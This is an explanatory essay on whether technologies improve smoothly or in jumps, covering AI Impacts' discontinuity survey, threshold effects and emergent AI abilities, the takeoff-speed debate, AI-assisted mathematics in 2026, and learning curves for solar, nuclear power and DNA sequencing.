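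Telecommunications also progressed smoothly by a broad measure, the amount of information a link can carry multiplied by the distance it covers. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) found no jump in this measure between 1840 and 2015, a period that includes both Atlantic cables. It also found none in optical fibre or in total transatlantic capacity. AI Impacts warns of uncorrected errors on the page but thinks they are unlikely to change the result.

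The survey included two AI trends, and neither had a jump large enough to count. In chess ratings, the biggest jump was four years. The other trend was error rates in the ImageNet contest for labelling photographs. AlexNet, the neural network that won in 2012 and persuaded many researchers to take up neural networks, was only a few years ahead of the trend set by earlier winners. But AI Impacts had just two years of earlier results to compare it with, so this is weak evidence that progress in image recognition was smooth. The comparison also doesn't measure how much AlexNet changed the methods researchers used afterwards.

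### Where jumps were common

AI Impacts sorted its metrics by what they describe. A product feature is one desirable quality of a usable object, such as the size of a ship. A technical feature is a physical quantity, such as the temperature at which a material superconducts. Product performance is closer to the object's purpose, such as how much cotton one worker can clean in a day.

| Type of metric | Trends | Jumps | Jumps per trend | Large jumps per trend |
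|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 73 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Technical features | 8 | 8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Product performance | 6 | 2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

This is probably because engineers can push one feature a long way if they give up others. The Paris Gun fired shells 42 kilometres into the air, but the shells were small, the barrel wore out quickly and the gun was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. Its range was enough for Germany's purpose, which was to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been possible for some time before anyone thought it worth building. A metric that also included accuracy and destructive power would have shown a much smaller advance, or none.

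Other jumps came from unusually large spending on one object. Trends in the size of objects had more than five jumps each, compared with about two for the average trend. The *Great Eastern* was built because Brunel wanted it and found the money. Nobody built anything taller than the pyramids for nearly four thousand years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311, so the height record depended on what rulers would pay for as well as on what builders could do. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, although physics also contributed a lot to the jump in explosives.

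The difference between types of metric is probably smaller than the table suggests. About half of the 88 jumps come from overlapping measures of structure height and ship size. Product features are also easy to measure, which makes their jumps easier to find. All ten trends that switched between a linear and an exponential shape had jumps, compared with about half of the 20 with a consistent shape, so some of the jumps may reflect a poor choice of curve.

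### Sempere's estimate

In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology, a list that nobody had compiled with jumps in mind. Sempere judged each one, mostly from its Wikipedia entry. Nineteen seemed to have jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. Twelve of the 50, or 24 percent, had big jumps.

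To compare this with AI Impacts' result, Sempere guessed that a third of the big jumps would qualify as large and robust, which would be 4 in 50, or roughly 10 percent of technologies. An AI Impacts researcher replied that the survey had covered eight of the 50 and found large robust jumps in three. That fits the guess of a third, but eight is a very small sample.

Sempere also estimated how long technologies take to jump. Excluding printing, those with big jumps took an average of 88 years, counted from 1750 or from the technology's beginning if that was later. This suggests that a technology that will jump at some point has about a 1 percent chance of doing so each year. Multiplying this by the 10 percent of technologies that jump gives 0.1 percent a year, the same as AI Impacts' figure. The match is partly luck, because counting from each technology's first mention and including printing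 raises the average to 1,055 years and makes the final rate about a tenth as high.

Sempere could include technologies without good data, but relied on quick personal judgements and admits that someone interested in jumps may see too many. AI Impacts took measurements, but Sempere thinks its "robust" label excludes real jumps that were poorly recorded. The main example is the fall in book prices after the printing press, which AI Impacts left out because the data are uncertain and prices had fallen about as sharply not long before, probably when paper replaced parchment.

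The AI Impacts researcher also objected that a broad category such as robotics contains many separate trends and so has more chances to jump than a narrow one such as condoms. Sempere went back to the list and found big jumps in 24 percent of the broad categories and the same share of the narrow ones. Medium-sized jumps were more common in the broad categories, at 29 percent compared with 10 percent in the narrow ones.

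For AI, Sempere raised the chance of a large robust jump from 10 to 30 percent, and the yearly rate from 1 to 2 percent if AI is a technology that jumps. Sempere describes the adjustment as a forecaster's hunch, made partly because GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, looked like a possible jump. Other commenters disagreed because GPT-3 had followed a known relationship between a model's size and its performance. One of them also estimated that a secret AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would have cost about $1 trillion at the time, ten thousand times as much as the largest known AI projects. But the computing power used for AI was growing so fast that the project would have been slightly less than four years ahead of the trend.

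## Thresholds: how steady improvement produces sudden results

A threshold effect is a sudden change in one quantity that results from a steady change in another. For example, a pond cools a little each night in autumn until one morning it has ice on it. Steady improvement in a technology can likewise produce a sudden jump in results, so such a jump doesn't prove that the technology itself jumped.

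Some thresholds are physical, such as the size at which a nuclear reactor can sustain a chain reaction. Others exist because many tasks are about equally hard, so a system that can do a few of them will soon do most. A scoring method can also create an apparent threshold if it gives no credit for partial success.

### The chain reaction

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and, on average, between two and three new neutrons. Some of these escape and other materials absorb some, but the rest can split more nuclei. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from each fission that cause another fission. This table starts with a million neutrons.

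| k | After 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 366,000 | 43 |
| 1.00 | 1 million | 1 million |
| 1.01 | 2.7 million | 21 billion |

A difference of 2 percent in k separates near-extinction from growth of about 21,000 times.

In 1942, a team led by the physicist Enrico Fermi built the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago, by stacking graphite and uranium. A bigger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface, so each layer slightly raised k, the ratio of neutrons in one round of fission to those in the round before. According to the Nuclear Museum, the finished pile had 57 layers, and cadmium rods held the reaction back by absorbing neutrons. On 2 December, one of the scientists pulled out the rods, and the reaction sustained itself. The US government's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, put k at about 1.0006 with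 all the absorbers out. At that value, the number of neutrons takes nearly 1,200 rounds to double.

The builders took measurements as they built the pile, partly to avoid reaching the critical size by accident. The pile still became critical before it reached its planned size, because earlier experiments had given values of k that were slightly too low. Measuring the underlying quantity can help people predict a threshold, but a small measurement error can still make the predicted date wrong.

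### The jump in explosive power

Critical mass explains why a single bomb goes off suddenly, but very little of why nuclear weapons were so much more powerful than earlier weapons. Grace (2015) separates the two in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* because Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long warned about advanced AI, had used a nuclear reactor as an analogy for how AI might improve slowly until it could improve itself, and then improve very fast. His analogy is about a single reactor going critical and has nothing to do with the historical jump in the power of weapons.

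In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT, weight for weight. By 1945 the best was 4,500 times as powerful. Nuclear and conventional explosives both work by chain reaction, but the jump was this large because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones and there is no energy source in between. Physicists discovered fission in 1938, and Grace points out that even if nuclear weapons had grown stronger gradually from then until 1945, each year would still have equaled roughly a thousand years of progress at the old rate.

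The survey's figure of about 7,000 years for the whole jump assumes an exponential trend. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* still gives more than 3,000 years with a linear trend, or with an exponential trend that leaves out early gunpowder.

Cost tells a different story.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
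| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Atomic bombs to 1946, production only | $16,800 |
| Atomic bombs to 1946, including development | $111,000 |
| US plan for 3,000 weapons, 2013 | $400 |

The first atomic bombs seem unlikely to have been cheaper than conventional explosives of the same power, and may have been more expensive. The evidence is weak, because AI Impacts found no long record of prices, and the 1920 figures cover only the explosive material while the nuclear figures cover the whole bomb. In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, estimates that by 1950 nuclear weapons were about ten times cheaper than firebombing per person killed. On that estimate, a general who watched only costs would have had a few years of warning.

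AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that people search hardest for improvements on the metrics they care about most, and that progress on those metrics will be smooth if there are plenty of small improvements to find. Armies cared more about cost than about weight. A commenter on Christiano's post objects that cost per ton doesn't capture what changed, which was that a single bomber could now destroy a city. By that measure the change was sudden, although the bombers of the time were slow and easy to shoot down.

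### Many tasks of similar difficulty

Suppose a list of problems has an average difficulty of 100 points, and a system solves every problem whose difficulty is no higher than its ability. The difficulties follow a bell curve, so most are near the average. The system's ability rises by 5 points every year. The table compares a list whose difficulties are widely spread (a standard deviation of 10 points) to one whose difficulties are closer together (5 points).

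| Year | Ability | Solved, wide spread | Solved, narrow spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 2% | 0.003% |
| 1 | 85 | 7% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 90 | 16% | 2% |
| 3 | 95 | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 105 | 69% | 84% |
| 6 | 110 | 84% | 98% |
| 7 | 115 | 93% | 99.9% |
| 8 | 120 | 98% | nearly 100% |

On the narrow list, the system solves almost nothing for two years and most of the problems three years later, even though it improves at a steady rate throughout. An observer who counted only solved problems would see a dramatic acceleration, then a slowdown as the list ran out, both caused by which problems were on the list.

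The change is more sudden when the problems are closer together in difficulty. Open problems in mathematics may be an extreme case, because mathematicians have already solved the ones they could. The remaining problems start just beyond what people have managed, so a system that passes that level could become able to solve many of them.

### Mathematics in 2026

Before 2026, mathematicians settled famous problems slowly. METR's *Q* (2026), an August note on whether AI has sped up discovery, compiled the record for several lists of open problems. Mathematicians had settled 13 of the problems on Ben Green's list of 100 between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year. They had settled 17 of 78 open problems in computational geometry, all but four of them by 2010. In the first seven months of 2026, AI helped settle all or part of three problems from these and similar lists. METR called that weak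 evidence of acceleration.

In early October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, most of them produced by a standard procedure that used about three hours of computing per result. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 each. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and finds that 32 of the top 100 were resolved in six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

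The old rate was at most 0.91 solutions a year, since there were fewer than 32 in 34 years. At that rate, the 32 new solutions would have taken at least 35 years. They took half a year, which puts the list at least 34 years ahead of its trend. A single advance of that size would count as a moderate discontinuity on AI Impacts' scale, but these were 32 advances, each worth about a year of progress at the old rate. They are better described as a change of slope, from less than one problem a year to 64. The new rate can't last on this list, because the remaining 68 problems would all be solved in 13 months.

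The number of solutions rose 70-fold, but the recent trends in Epoch AI's metrics of AI ability are at most about three times as steep as the older ones. The bell-curve model assumes that ability rises at a perfectly steady rate. The actual rate did change, but far less than the number of solutions did. If many of the problems are similarly difficult, that could explain much of the difference.

Effort could account for some of it too. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to its model, and no group of mathematicians has ever made a serious attempt on that many at once. Some old problems were also easier than their age suggests. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a public list of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, suspected that modern methods would solve many of the obscure ones. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on the list changed from "open" to "solved" between the start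 of 2024 and August 2025, but some of these had been solved years earlier without anyone updating the record. It is therefore uncertain how quickly Erdős problems were being solved before AI, and METR's reconstruction shows a rise in the pace in 2024 that METR can't explain.

Most of the problems are probably still too hard for OpenAI's model. By Leech and colleagues' figures, it fully solved 63 percent of the 372 problems, or about 6 percent of the 4,000. If the difficulties of the 4,000 followed a bell curve, a gain in ability of one standard deviation would raise that share to about 29 percent, and a second equal gain would raise it to about 67 percent. This is only an illustration, because nobody knows the shape of the curve, and open problems could have a long tail of very hard ones.

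*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses a harder list of problems, which gives a lower starting point. Bloom picked 68 of the 652 Erdős problems then open, based on their interest and difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 3 percent of them on a budget of $300 per problem. Because the problems and the budget stay fixed, later scores will be better evidence about the bell curve than a count of whichever problems AI has solved.

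### Discoveries outside mathematics

If AI had become better at everything, other kinds of discovery should have sped up too. METR looked for changes in slope around January 2026 and found very uneven results.

| Metric | Earlier record | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws found in OpenSSL (encryption software) | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August |
| Security flaws found in cURL (file-transfer software) | 9 in 2025 | 36 by 24 June |
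| Security flaws found in Firefox | 210 in 2025 | 342 by 4 August |
| New combinatorics papers per month | 368 on average in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Strength of the chess program Stockfish | About 50 Elo points a year since 2013 | No acceleration |
| Best bound on the speed of matrix multiplication | Six tiny improvements since 2010 | No acceleration |

METR offers several possible reasons, including heavy spending on finding security flaws, differences in how well AI suits each field, and discoveries that companies keep secret. Thresholds could also explain part of the pattern. An attempt to find a security flaw or solve an open problem either succeeds or fails, so the number of successes can rise sharply once AI reaches the level of ability that many of them require. Algorithm speed improves by degrees, and few easy gains may remain on a record that people have worked on for decades.

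This explanation should not carry too much weight. AI received credit for only 11 percent of the Firefox flaws and about 1 percent of the flaws in Microsoft's products, where the number found also rose steeply. Many of the new flaws were minor. In the first half of 2026, the number of flaws reported rose by 45 percent, while the number known to have been exploited rose by 10 percent, although attackers can take months to exploit a flaw after its discovery. METR's cautious verdict on mathematics is out of date because it predates the October results.

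### Emergent abilities

Researchers had argued about sudden abilities in AI well before it could solve open problems. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Their examples included short arithmetic problems, on which the smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero. Scores rose sharply in the version with 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Nobody could have predicted this rise by extending the smaller models' scores, which worried people who wanted to know what the next model could do.

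Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the sudden jumps in language models' abilities came from how the tests were scored. Suppose a problem has a ten-digit answer that earns credit only if every digit is right. If errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is the chance of getting one digit right, raised to the tenth power.

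| Chance of getting each digit right | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting the whole answer right | 0.1% | 0.6% | 3% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

The model improves steadily along the top row, but its score stays near zero for the first half of the table. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic, the sudden rise became a smooth one. They also found that more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that models often got better at predicting the right answer before their scores rose.

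Whether this makes the jump an illusion depends on how the answer will be used. A bank transfer with nine of the ten account digits correct goes to the wrong account, and a proof with one false step may prove nothing. For such tasks the all-or-nothing score is the relevant one, and the jump in usefulness is real. Schaeffer and colleagues' finding is more valuable as advice to forecasters, who can look for a finer measure that changes earlier.

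Later work suggests that this helps, but not always. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that performance on some tests was no better than guessing until a model's error in predicting text fell below a certain value. This held even with scores that gave partial credit, so scoring can't explain every case. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that extra training on a task made the ability appear in smaller models. In some cases this let them predict an ability before it appeared in models trained with four times as much computation.

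The most detailed example comes from *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which describes a small neural network trained to add numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock. The network memorised its training examples early, failed on new ones for a long time, and then quite suddenly got them right. The researchers analysed its internal workings and found that the general method had been forming gradually before scores on new examples improved. But they could measure that progress only after they had worked out what the method was, so such measurements are not much use for predicting an ability that nobody has seen yet.

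### Does a slightly worse version come first?

Thresholds matter to AI forecasters largely because of a dispute about how much warning the world will get before AI becomes extremely powerful. Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) argues that there will be plenty of visible change beforehand. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Many people will be trying to build powerful AI.
2. For most technologies, a slightly worse version is easier to work out than the full version. It may be slower, more expensive, less reliable or less general.
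3. If many people are trying, and the worse version is easier and almost as useful, someone will build it first.
4. An AI slightly worse than an extremely powerful one would itself transform the world.

On this view, then, the world will already be changing very fast when the most powerful systems arrive. Christiano's test is whether the world economy doubles in some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years would still be much faster than the world economy has ever grown, so the view's usual name, "slow takeoff", is misleading.

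The historical cases give the second and third premises fair support, but also show where they fail. Very few people wanted a ship as large as the *Great Eastern*, so nobody had built the sizes in between. The Atlantic telegraph had no slightly worse version that was almost as useful, because a cable that crosses nine-tenths of the ocean carries no messages. Christiano accepts nuclear weapons as an exception, because physics leaves a gap between chemical and nuclear energy, wars depend heavily on explosive power, and it is hard to make a nuclear bomb that is cheaper but weaker. AI has thousands of researchers, a large market and many ways to be slightly worse, so it looks more like the ordinary case. The argument is weakest if some key ability works only when all of its parts are in place.

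Yudkowsky thinks AI has such a threshold, and his main evidence is the difference between humans and chimpanzees. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same basic design. The two lines separated only several million years ago, which left evolution little time to add complicated new machinery. Yet human achievements, such as reaching the Moon, go far beyond three times what chimpanzees have managed. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that modest improvements to a brain can bring enormous gains in what its owner can do. If so, a modest improvement to an AI might do the same.

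Christiano replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for finding food, avoiding predators and managing rivals, not for skill at technology. There may have been easy ways to make them better at science that selection didn't favor. Once such abilities became an advantage, they improved quickly. AI companies, by contrast, look for useful abilities all the time, so they should make the easy improvements early rather than leave many to arrive at once.

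Yudkowsky answers that evolution didn't select humans for scientific ability either. It selected them for skills such as making stone tools and outwitting one another, and those skills turned out to extend to building rockets. Similarly, a company that trains an AI model to predict text and solve exercises with known answers may not know which broader abilities the model will gain. This is a good reply to the claim that developers will always see gains coming. It is less convincing as evidence for a large jump, because companies test each model on a wide range of tasks and can change course within months, which evolution could not do.

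Part of the human advantage also came from culture. A person who is only slightly better than a chimpanzee at learning from others can inherit thousands of years of discoveries, if the group learns slightly more in each generation than it forgets. Knowledge then accumulates, much as a chain reaction grows once its multiplication factor passes 1. Language models already learn from most of what people have written down, so they may have had this gain from the start. They could make another such gain if they become able to build on their own discoveries without human help.

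In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky also attacked the fourth premise. He argued that regulation and slow adoption could keep almost-powerful AI from having much effect on the economy, so the four-year doubling that Christiano expects might never happen. He also thought a smooth trend would be little comfort in any case, because nobody knows which level of error in predicting text corresponds to which dangerous ability. Research on emergent abilities mostly supports this. Forecasters have become better at predicting scores on known tests, but they still can't use a smooth curve to predict which abilities future models will have.

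Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a prediction they disagreed on, and settled on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the probability at about 8 percent, and Yudkowsky put it at 16 percent or more. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky by only about two to one, and both had thought it unlikely.

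A later case from mathematics fits Christiano's view better. The Riemann hypothesis says that certain points, which govern how the prime numbers are spaced, all lie on the centre line of a strip. Until October 2026 nobody could rule out such points in more than a sliver at the strip's edges. OpenAI's model then ruled them out in a quarter of the strip. Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Frank Calegari as saying that no one had imagined proving this without the full hypothesis. So a slightly worse version did come first, about six weeks before the full proof.

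## Learning curves: how cost falls as production grows

Many manufactured goods get cheaper as factories make more of them. In 1936 Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the American aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published data showing that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20 percent each time the total number built doubled. Economists call this relation a learning curve, an experience curve or Wright's law:

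C = C0·x^(-b)

A learning curve relates unit cost to cumulative production by the formula C = C0 · x^(-b), where C is the cost of a unit, C0 is the cost of the first unit, and x is the total number of units made so far. The exponent b determines how quickly cost falls. Each doubling of x multiplies cost by 2^(-b), so if a doubling cuts cost to 80 percent of its previous level, b is about 0.32. The learning rate is the percentage by which cost falls with each doubling, in this case 20 percent.

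| Units made so far | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 64 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a unit | 100 | 80 | 64 | 51 | 26 | 11 |

Each doubling of cumulative production takes as many units as all earlier production combined, so costs keep falling quickly only if production keeps growing. A factory that made the same number of aircraft every year would halve its cost per aircraft between the end of its first year and the middle of its ninth, but would not halve it again until its 75th year.

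According to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, Wright's hypothesis concerned the average labour cost of all the aircraft built so far. If that average falls by 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative production, the newest aircraft takes about a third less labour than the average, and its labour cost also falls by 20 percent per doubling. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, notes that Wright was careful not to call the result a learning curve and offered three possible explanations for it. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright considered only better ways of making a fixed design. Later researchers applied the formula to whole industries, where designs also change.

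### Wright's law and Moore's law

If production grows by 30 percent a year, cumulative production soon grows at the same rate. Cost is then multiplied each year by 1.3^(-0.32), or 0.92, so it falls by about 8 percent a year. If production grew by 10 percent a year, cost would fall by 3 percent a year, and if production doubled every year, cost would fall by 20 percent a year.

Wright's law and the general form of Moore's law fit the same data equally well whenever production grows exponentially, because both then give a steady yearly fall in cost. They differ when the growth rate of production changes, since progress under Moore's law depends only on time. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of solar panels, whose production was doubling about every three years. With an exponent of 0.38, which is typical for solar,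 Wright's law gives a yearly fall in cost of about 8 percent. If production started doubling every two years, cost would fall by about 12 percent a year under Wright's law, but still by about 8 percent under Moore's law.

So the choice of law matters a great deal to a government considering subsidising a technology, but very little to a forecaster who expects production to grow as before.

### When cheaper goods create their own demand

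Lower costs usually lead to more sales, which add to cumulative production and lower costs again. Let e be the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which yearly sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. If price follows cost, yearly production is proportional to C^(-e). Putting Wright's law in place of C gives

dx/dt ∝ x^(be)

This is the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p with p = be. Growth is hyperbolic only if be is above 1, which means each doubling of cumulative production must lower the price enough to more than double yearly sales. With b at 0.32, the elasticity e must be above 3.1. If e is 1.5, a doubling of cumulative production cuts the price by 20 percent and raises yearly sales by only 40 percent, so percentage growth slows.

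The required elasticity is lower for technologies that learn faster. The table uses growth rates and exponents from Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*

| Technology | Cost per year | Cumulative production per year | Learning rate | Elasticity needed for hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disk drives | −45% | +84% | 47% | 1.1 |
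| Transistors | −39% | +79% | 44% | 1.2 |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | −36% | +89% | 38% | 1.5 |
| Solar modules | −11% | +37% | 23% | 2.6 |
| Beer | −4% | +16% | 15% | 4.3 |
| Primary aluminium | −2% | +10% | 13% | 4.9 |
| Wind turbines | −4% | +43% | 5% | 14 |

None of these technologies seems to have passed the threshold for long. If falling prices alone had driven the growth in solar module production, the elasticity would have been about 2.6, and the product *be* would have been almost exactly 1. But subsidies and rising incomes also increased demand, so the true elasticity was probably lower. The same reasoning applies to every row, because in steady exponential growth the last column is the growth rate of production divided by the rate at which cost falls.

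Even when the loop between falling cost and rising demand is too weak to run away, it can greatly increase growth. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, describe a model by the economist William Nordhaus in which cost also falls at a yearly rate *a* for reasons unrelated to production, and demand also grows at a yearly rate *d* for reasons unrelated to price. Production then grows at a rate of (*ae* + *d*)/(1 − *be*), where *b* measures how strongly cost falls as production grows and *e* how strongly demand rises as price falls. With *b* at 0.32 and *e* at 1.5, the denominator is 0.52, so the loop almost doubles the growth that *a* and *d* would produce without it. As *be* approaches 1, this amplification grows without limit.

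### Testing the law

Nagy and colleagues tested six formulas on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy. For each past date, they fitted every formula to the earlier data and compared its forecasts with what came next. Wright's law did best, but Moore's law was close behind because production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. A formula based on yearly production alone, which represents economies of scale, was slightly worse at short range. Another, which combined time with cumulative production, fitted past data well but made such poor forecasts that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

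Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between forecasting formulas.

How wrong should a forecaster expect to be? Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated cost as a random walk with a downward drift, and Lafond and colleagues extended the method to learning curves. For a steady trend, the expected squared error in the logarithm of cost is

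K²(τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of a year's random deviation, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from random deviations that accumulate after the forecast, and the second comes from error in the estimated trend. For solar modules, K is about 0.15. With 40 years of data, a ten-year forecast should typically be out by a factor of about 1.7 in either direction. With only five years of data, the factor is 2.3.

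Lafond and colleagues tested forecasts on 51 technologies and found that Wright's law beat Moore's law only slightly, even when they gave it the true future production figures, which no real forecaster would have. Some of the fitted exponents are also hard to believe. Milk production improved by 2 percent a year while cumulative output grew by less than 1 percent, which implies an 83 percent improvement per doubling of cumulative output. Most of that progress must have come from something other than dairy farmers' accumulated output.

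### Cause and effect

A learning curve can forecast cost well even if production does not lower cost. Suppose a product's cost falls by 3 percent a year only because other industries supply better materials. Rising incomes add 5 percent a year to demand and, with a price elasticity of 1.5, the falling price adds another 4.5 percent, so production grows by 9.5 percent a year. An analyst who plotted cost against cumulative production would find an exponent of 3/9.5, or about 0.32, which matches Wright's 20 percent curve. But if a subsidy increased production, the product's cost would not fall any faster.

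The Second World War offers a way around this problem. US defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and military needs, not falling prices, determined most orders. Production also rose, levelled off and fell, so cumulative production was not as closely tied to time as it is in peacetime. For example, Ford's output of M-20 armoured cars peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, yet the labour needed per car kept falling.

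Lafond and colleagues collected three sets of wartime records and estimated the effects of experience and of time separately.

| Wartime records | Fall in cost per doubling of experience | Share of the total fall due to time alone |
|---|---|---|
| Labour hours for aircraft, ships and vehicles (152 series) | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of military products (523 products) | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices (7 branches of the War Department) | 7% | 54% |

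They conclude that experience and time each explain about half of the fall in costs. That is good evidence that a surge in orders lowers costs, but by less than an ordinary learning curve implies. When they left out time, the labour records gave the familiar 20 percent fall with each doubling of cumulative production.

The labour result is the most reliable of the three. The effect of experience on contract prices disappears if each branch has its own time trend, although seven branches are too few for this test to be conclusive. The estimates also depend on guesses about how many similar items factories had made before the war. An earlier study of Boeing's B-17 bomber plant reached the opposite conclusion, because productivity there stopped improving once production slowed. "Experience" in these records also includes anything that grows with production, such as research and new machinery,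 so the wartime data can't show how much workers and managers learned by practice.

Most wartime factories mass-produced fixed designs, as in Wright's original data. The result is less certain for technologies that improve mainly through new designs.

### Solar modules

Solar panels have one of the longest records of any learning curve. Over 41 years, cumulative production grew by 37 percent a year and the price fell by 11 percent a year, which gives the 23 percent learning rate in the table above. For most of that time, solar electricity cost much more than power from the grid. Early buyers, such as satellite builders, had no cheap alternative. Later buyers were households and companies that received subsidies.

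Demand should respond more strongly to price cuts as a technology approaches the price of its rivals. A 10 percent cut wins few customers while solar power costs five times as much as coal power, but when the two are nearly level, the same cut can win over a whole region. If it doubled yearly sales, the elasticity would be about 6.6. With solar's exponent of 0.38, the product *be* would be 2.5, well above the threshold, and the percentage growth rate would rise for a while, then fall as the market filled up. Solar plants also all reach peak output around midday, so without storage, each extra panel supplies power when there is already plenty.

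Coal power can't keep matching solar's falling costs indefinitely, because part of its cost is the coal itself. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) contrasts commodities such as coal with technologies, whose costs tend to fall over the long run. Nagy and colleagues put wholesale coal power at about 5 cents per kilowatt-hour and did not expect it to get cheaper. Using data up to 2009, they forecast that residential solar would cost 6 cents in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. Large solar plants cost about two-thirds as much as residential systems, so their power would cost about 4 cents, less than coal.

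Even when a cost trend is reliable, the date when one technology becomes cheaper than another is uncertain. Suppose a solar module costs twice as much as a rival whose price stays flat. Given solar's average rate of cost decline and its yearly variation, Farmer and Lafond's random walk model gives a 40 percent chance that solar will be cheaper within five years, 83 percent after ten and 95 percent after fifteen.

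Solar became the cheapest source of new electricity in much of the world, but its growth did not accelerate. Yearly installations rose from under 20 gigawatts in 2010 to about 600 in 2024, a little under 30 percent a year and slightly slower than before 2010. Being cheaper than its rivals seems to have kept solar growing at close to its old rate, even as the market became more than thirty times as large and many governments cut subsidies.

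Solar module prices fell from around $2 a watt in 2010 to around 10 cents in 2024, while cumulative capacity rose roughly fiftyfold. That is a fall of about 40 percent per doubling of capacity, compared with 23 percent in the earlier record. Part of the fall was temporary, because by 2024 Chinese manufacturers had built too many factories and were selling at or below cost.

### Nuclear power stations

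Nuclear reactors became more expensive as companies built more of them. After adjusting for inflation, American reactors begun in the mid-1970s cost several times as much per kilowatt as those begun in the late 1960s. France had better conditions for learning, because one state utility built dozens of similar plants. In a 2010 study, Arnulf Grubler nevertheless found that the French cost per kilowatt more than tripled between the first reactors and the last. Figures that France's state auditors published later show a smaller rise. If costs had followed Wright's 20 percent curve, a tenfold increase in the number of reactors would have cut the cost by half.

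Builders of nuclear plants had little chance to repeat the same work. Regulators tightened safety rules while plants were under construction, so crews had to redo finished parts, and long delays added interest costs. Each new generation of reactors was also larger and more complicated. Complexity slows learning in general, because improving one part of a complicated machine often requires changing others.

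Part of the rise comes from measuring cost per kilowatt, which leaves out the added safety that later reactors were meant to provide. But utilities had to pay the full price, and those in the United States responded by cancelling orders, which left even fewer plants to learn from. South Korea kept building a few standard designs and reported modest falls in cost.

### DNA sequencing

According to Robeco's *Economic AI*, the costs of transistors, solar modules and lithium-ion batteries each took about 30 years to fall by more than 99 percent. The cost of DNA sequencing fell that much in ten years, between 2003 and 2013, and most of the fall came in a few years.

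The US National Human Genome Research Institute has tracked what its sequencing centres would spend to read one human genome.

| Date | Cost of one genome |
|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95 million |
| October 2007 | $7.1 million |
| October 2008 | $340,000 |
| October 2011 | $7,700 |

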